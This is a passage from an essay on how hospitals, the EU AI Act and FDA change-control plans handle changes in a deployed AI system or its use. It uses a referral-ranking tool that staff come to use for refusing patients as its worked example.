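The hospital can also set some limits that its managers cannot loosen. These should concern harm to patients, because a fixed limit on the software's error rate could become too lenient as the work around it changed. A limit such as "at most 1 in 200 patients with warning signs waits more than 14 days" would keep its meaning. If the hospital cannot meet that limit, it has to improve the software, add staff or stop using the system. Fixed limits protect only against harms that somebody foresaw, so any member of staff should be able to ask for a new one.

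The last safeguard is a written reason for every change to a requirement. The board can test that reason by asking whether the hospital would make the same change if the software easily met the existing requirement. If new research shows that one group of patients can safely wait 21 days, the hospital might sensibly relax the 14-day limit for them however well the software performs. If the only reason is that the software keeps missing the limit, the change fails the test, because missing the limit doesn't show that patients can safely wait longer.

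Real cases can be less clear, because people may look for research that supports a longer wait only after the software has failed. The board could therefore also require a search for evidence that patients should be seen sooner. It should compare each proposal with the original rule, because a hospital could move from 14 days to 16, then 18, then 21 without ever approving a change that looks large.

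An organisation that wants to lower its standards could first change the process for approving such changes. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that a procedure for managing change must itself be open to change and that the argument can become recursive, so they limit how far their template goes. A hospital, for example, could give the power to change its approval rules to a body outside its management, such as a regulator.

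## Legal duties when a deployed system or its purpose changes

The European Union's AI Act and US medical device law both define when a system in use has changed enough to need a new safety assessment. Their rules are binding, unlike the safety frameworks that AI developers write for themselves or the re-evaluation triggers in a hospital's own safety case. In both laws, the main tests depend on changes to the product or its declared purpose.

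### How the EU AI Act defines a changed system

The EU's 2024 AI Act gives most safety duties to the *provider*, usually the developer, who markets the system or puts it into service under its own name. The deploying organisation, which the Act calls the *deployer*, has fewer duties.

The strictest rules cover *high-risk* systems. As Schnurr (2026) explains in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a system can be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of one, that needs an independent assessment under the EU laws listed in the Act's Annex I, such as those on medical devices. The other reason is that it has a purpose listed in Annex III, such as screening job applicants. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a *conformity assessment* to show that the system meets requirements for risk management, accuracy and human oversight, among others.

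Two definitions in *Article 3* of the European Commission's online edition determine when that assessment goes out of date. The *intended purpose* is the use that the provider intends, including the specific context and conditions, as the provider describes it in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. A *substantial modification* has to meet three conditions:

- The AI system changes after it goes on sale or into service.
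- The provider did not foresee or plan the change in its initial conformity assessment.
- The change affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, or modifies the purpose that the provider assessed.

A substantially modified system counts as a new one and needs a new conformity assessment. According to Schnurr, the EU's general guide to product rules lets the provider reuse tests of anything the modification did not affect. If a system continues to learn during use, changes that the provider specified in the initial assessment do not count as substantial. Providers can therefore reduce later reassessments by covering more of these changes in the initial assessment.

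A deploying organisation can become the provider in the eyes of the law. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, this happens if it does any of the following:

- (a) puts its own name on a high-risk system;
- (b) substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk;
- (c) modifies the intended purpose of a system that was not classified as high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

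The original provider then has to hand over technical documentation, explain known limitations and give access for testing. It does not have to do this if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. In that case, the deploying organisation could have all the provider's duties without the information it needs to carry them out.

In CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's Intended Purpose Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden*, Scannell, of the law firm William Fry, calls these provisions a potential "massive time bomb" because companies might become providers without realising it. The article gives the example of an employee who starts using Microsoft's Copilot assistant to screen CVs, which Microsoft forbids. Schnurr considers a milder case, in which staff ask a general assistant to summarise CVs but rank the candidates themselves, and finds it unclear whether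 the employer would become a provider.

### Duties during use and when they begin

The Act requires the provider to manage risks throughout a high-risk system's life, including risks from foreseeable misuse. The provider must also carry out *post-market monitoring*, which means collecting and reviewing experience from the system's use so that it can correct problems quickly.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deploying organisation to use and monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. The people who oversee the system must have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the organisation has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a risk covered by the Act, it must inform the provider or distributor and the authorities, and suspend use.

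These duties do not apply yet. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the main high-risk rules. Those rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to products covered by Annex I. The Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans and a template for them by 2 September 2027.

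High-risk systems already in service on the relevant date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, whose providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A private hospital that installs a tool before the relevant date and later changes only how it uses the tool might therefore never come under the rules.

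For medical devices, existing device law may also take precedence over some of the duties where it protects people at least as well. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which duties, and these could include those in Article 25.

### Planned changes to US medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises medical devices, and manufacturers generally have to make a new submission each time they want to modify one significantly, as McDermott+ explains in *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices*. Manufacturers can avoid some of these submissions with a *predetermined change control plan* (PCCP), because the FDA reviews specified future changes together with the original device.

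The FDA issued guidance on these plans for AI in December 2024 and a new version on 18 August 2025, according to the National Law Review's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025). The current version, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan describe three things. For a tool that ranks referrals, a developer might write:

| Part of the plan | Example |
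|---|---|
| The planned modifications | The developer will retrain the tool once a year on recent referral letters. |
| The method for developing, validating and introducing them | The developer will test each version on 5,000 letters that it did not use in training, and release it only if it recognises at least 95% of urgent letters overall and 93% in every age group. |
| An assessment of their impact | Retraining could improve average accuracy but make rare cancers harder to recognise, so the developer will test letters about those cancers separately. |

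If a retrained version passes these tests, the developer can release it without a new submission. A version that recognises only 91% of urgent letters about patients over 80 falls outside the plan, even if its average is high. A new function that reads X-rays also falls outside the plan, because the plan does not mention it. In either case, the ordinary rules determine whether the developer needs a new submission.

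The FDA also expects planned modifications to keep the device within its intended use. The developer of a tool that ranks referrals therefore could not list "refuse referrals automatically" as a future modification. Like the evolution requirements that software engineers write for adaptive systems, a plan covers only changes that somebody foresaw, and only those that the manufacturer makes to the device.

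### A ranking tool that staff use to refuse referrals

Suppose European and American regulators have both authorised a tool to help consultants rank referrals. A hospital receives 10,000 referral letters a year, and the tool puts 1,000 in its lowest group. Twenty of the patients in that group need a specialist. At first they wait longer than they should, but they all get an appointment.

Then the clinics fill up. Consultants begin to return some of the lowest-ranked letters to GPs after reading them carefully. Within a year, the consultants only skim these letters. Eventually a clerk returns all 1,000 with a standard reply. The code hasn't changed and the tool still makes the same 20 mistakes, but those 20 patients now get no appointment unless their GPs object.

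The European hospital's tool is a medical device that needed an independent assessment, so suppose that it is already high-risk and that the Act's duties apply in full. Rule (b) in Article 25 applies only after a substantial modification, which must be "a change to an AI system". If the system is just the software, a new use does not change it. Rule (c) covers a new purpose, but only for a system that was not already classified as high-risk. Neither rule therefore seems to apply when a hospital puts an unaltered high-risk system to a new use.

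A regulator could read the Act more broadly. Schnurr suggests that guidance should list changes to human oversight among those that may alter a system's risks. He also thinks that moving a system from one Annex III use to another can be assumed to be a substantial modification. In his example, however, a retailer that starts using its recruitment software to assess staff for promotion also reconfigures the software and gives it new data, and the hospital has done neither.

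Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use the provider intends. This makes it harder to see how a clerk's routine could modify the purpose, since the provider's documents still describe a tool for ranking. White & Case's *EU AI Act Handbook* (2025) criticises the Act for defining foreseeable misuse by reference to an intended purpose without explaining whose intention counts, but the definition in Article 3 does explain this.

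The result might be different if the developer had sold the tool as ordinary office software that was not high-risk. McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* explains that Annex III includes systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential services such as healthcare. A public hospital that used the software to refuse referrals might therefore become the provider under rule (c). The hospital could reply that it was judging medical need, not eligibility, and there would be no clear date when it went from ranking referrals to refusing them. But if the regulator won that argument, the office software would get a full assessment, while the medical device might not get a new one, even though it started under stricter rules.

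The developer could not necessarily avoid this by forbidding such uses in its terms of service. Such a ban is not enough if the developer's marketing or examples promote the forbidden use, according to datalawgy's summary, *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*. In that case, the software could have been high-risk from the start.

None of this makes the refusals lawful. If the instructions require a consultant to decide, the hospital is breaking its duty to follow them. But the duty to suspend a risky system refers to use "in accordance with the instructions", so it does not clearly apply to a hospital that ignores them. Perhaps the developer should have foreseen that a full clinic would turn away the lowest-ranked patients. The developer's monitoring could still miss the refusals, because the tool's logs may record how it ranked each letter but not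 what the clerk did next.

In the United States, the change control plan is irrelevant because nobody has modified the device. Under FDA regulation 21 CFR 801.4, a device's intended use depends on the intention of those legally responsible for its labelling. An authorised device does not acquire a new intended use solely because its manufacturer knows that healthcare providers use it differently. If the manufacturer advertised the tool as a way to turn patients away, the FDA could treat that as a new intended use. The hospital's own practice would probably not require a new submission. A patient who was turned away might be able to sue for negligence, but only after being harmed.

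| Change | Likely result under the EU AI Act | Likely result under FDA rules |
|---|---|---|
| The developer retrains the tool as planned | No new assessment | No new submission |
| The developer adds a function that refuses referrals | New assessment | New submission |
| Staff refuse the lowest-ranked referrals, using the same software | Possible breach of the instructions, but perhaps no new assessment | No new submission |
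| Consultants spend ten seconds on each letter instead of three minutes | Possible breach of the oversight duty, but probably no new assessment | No new submission |
| The hospital starts using the rankings mainly to save money | No new assessment | No new submission |

The last three changes could all put patients at greater risk. Schnurr gives an example in which even a well-planned update does so. One hospital system estimates patients' risk before surgery, and another uses that estimate to set how readily it raises an alarm afterwards. If the first system's developer recalibrates it under a plan declared in advance, the update probably does not count as substantial, but the second system may perform worse even though nobody has altered it.

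### Whether changes in working practice should trigger an assessment

A broader rule could require a new assessment whenever staff change how they use a system. If a hospital had 20 high-risk systems and changed the staffing or procedures around each one twice a month, it would need 480 assessments a year. Many of the changes would be improvements, such as having a second nurse check the lowest-ranked letters, and the hospital might put them off to avoid the paperwork.

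Schnurr similarly argues that providers and deploying organisations might stop improving their systems if too many software updates counted as substantial. He also warns that a low threshold for a change of purpose could turn many users of general-purpose AI into providers. His paper belongs to a series that received support or input from companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which may benefit from fewer assessments. The objection is still sound, because an authority that received hundreds of notices from every hospital would struggle to find the few that mattered.

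As a compromise, Schnurr suggests that regulators could periodically check whether small updates add up to a substantial modification. That would not catch the clerk who refuses referrals, because the software has not been updated. A similar check could cover how the system is used, with the hospital reporting each year how many of the lowest-ranked patients never got an appointment and how many of their letters a consultant had read in full. A rise from 0 to 1,000 refusals would require a new assessment, but a new staff rota would not. Counting patients without appointments would also prevent the hospital from hiding refusals by recording them as requests for more information.

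The AI Act already allows something close to this. The intended purpose includes the conditions of use, and the deploying organisation has to follow the instructions. A developer could therefore state in the instructions that a consultant must read every letter before the hospital refuses the referral, and that the hospital must report to the developer if it refuses more than 2% of referrals. The clerk's routine would then clearly break the law, and the developer would have a better chance of learning about it.

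Strict conditions make it easier to blame the hospital when something goes wrong, but they also make a developer's tool less attractive than a competitor's. Regulators could remove that disadvantage by requiring every developer to include conditions for certain decisions, such as refusing someone treatment. Regulators would not need to investigate the hospital's aims, because a consultant would have to read the letter whether the hospital wanted to save money or to see the sickest patients first.
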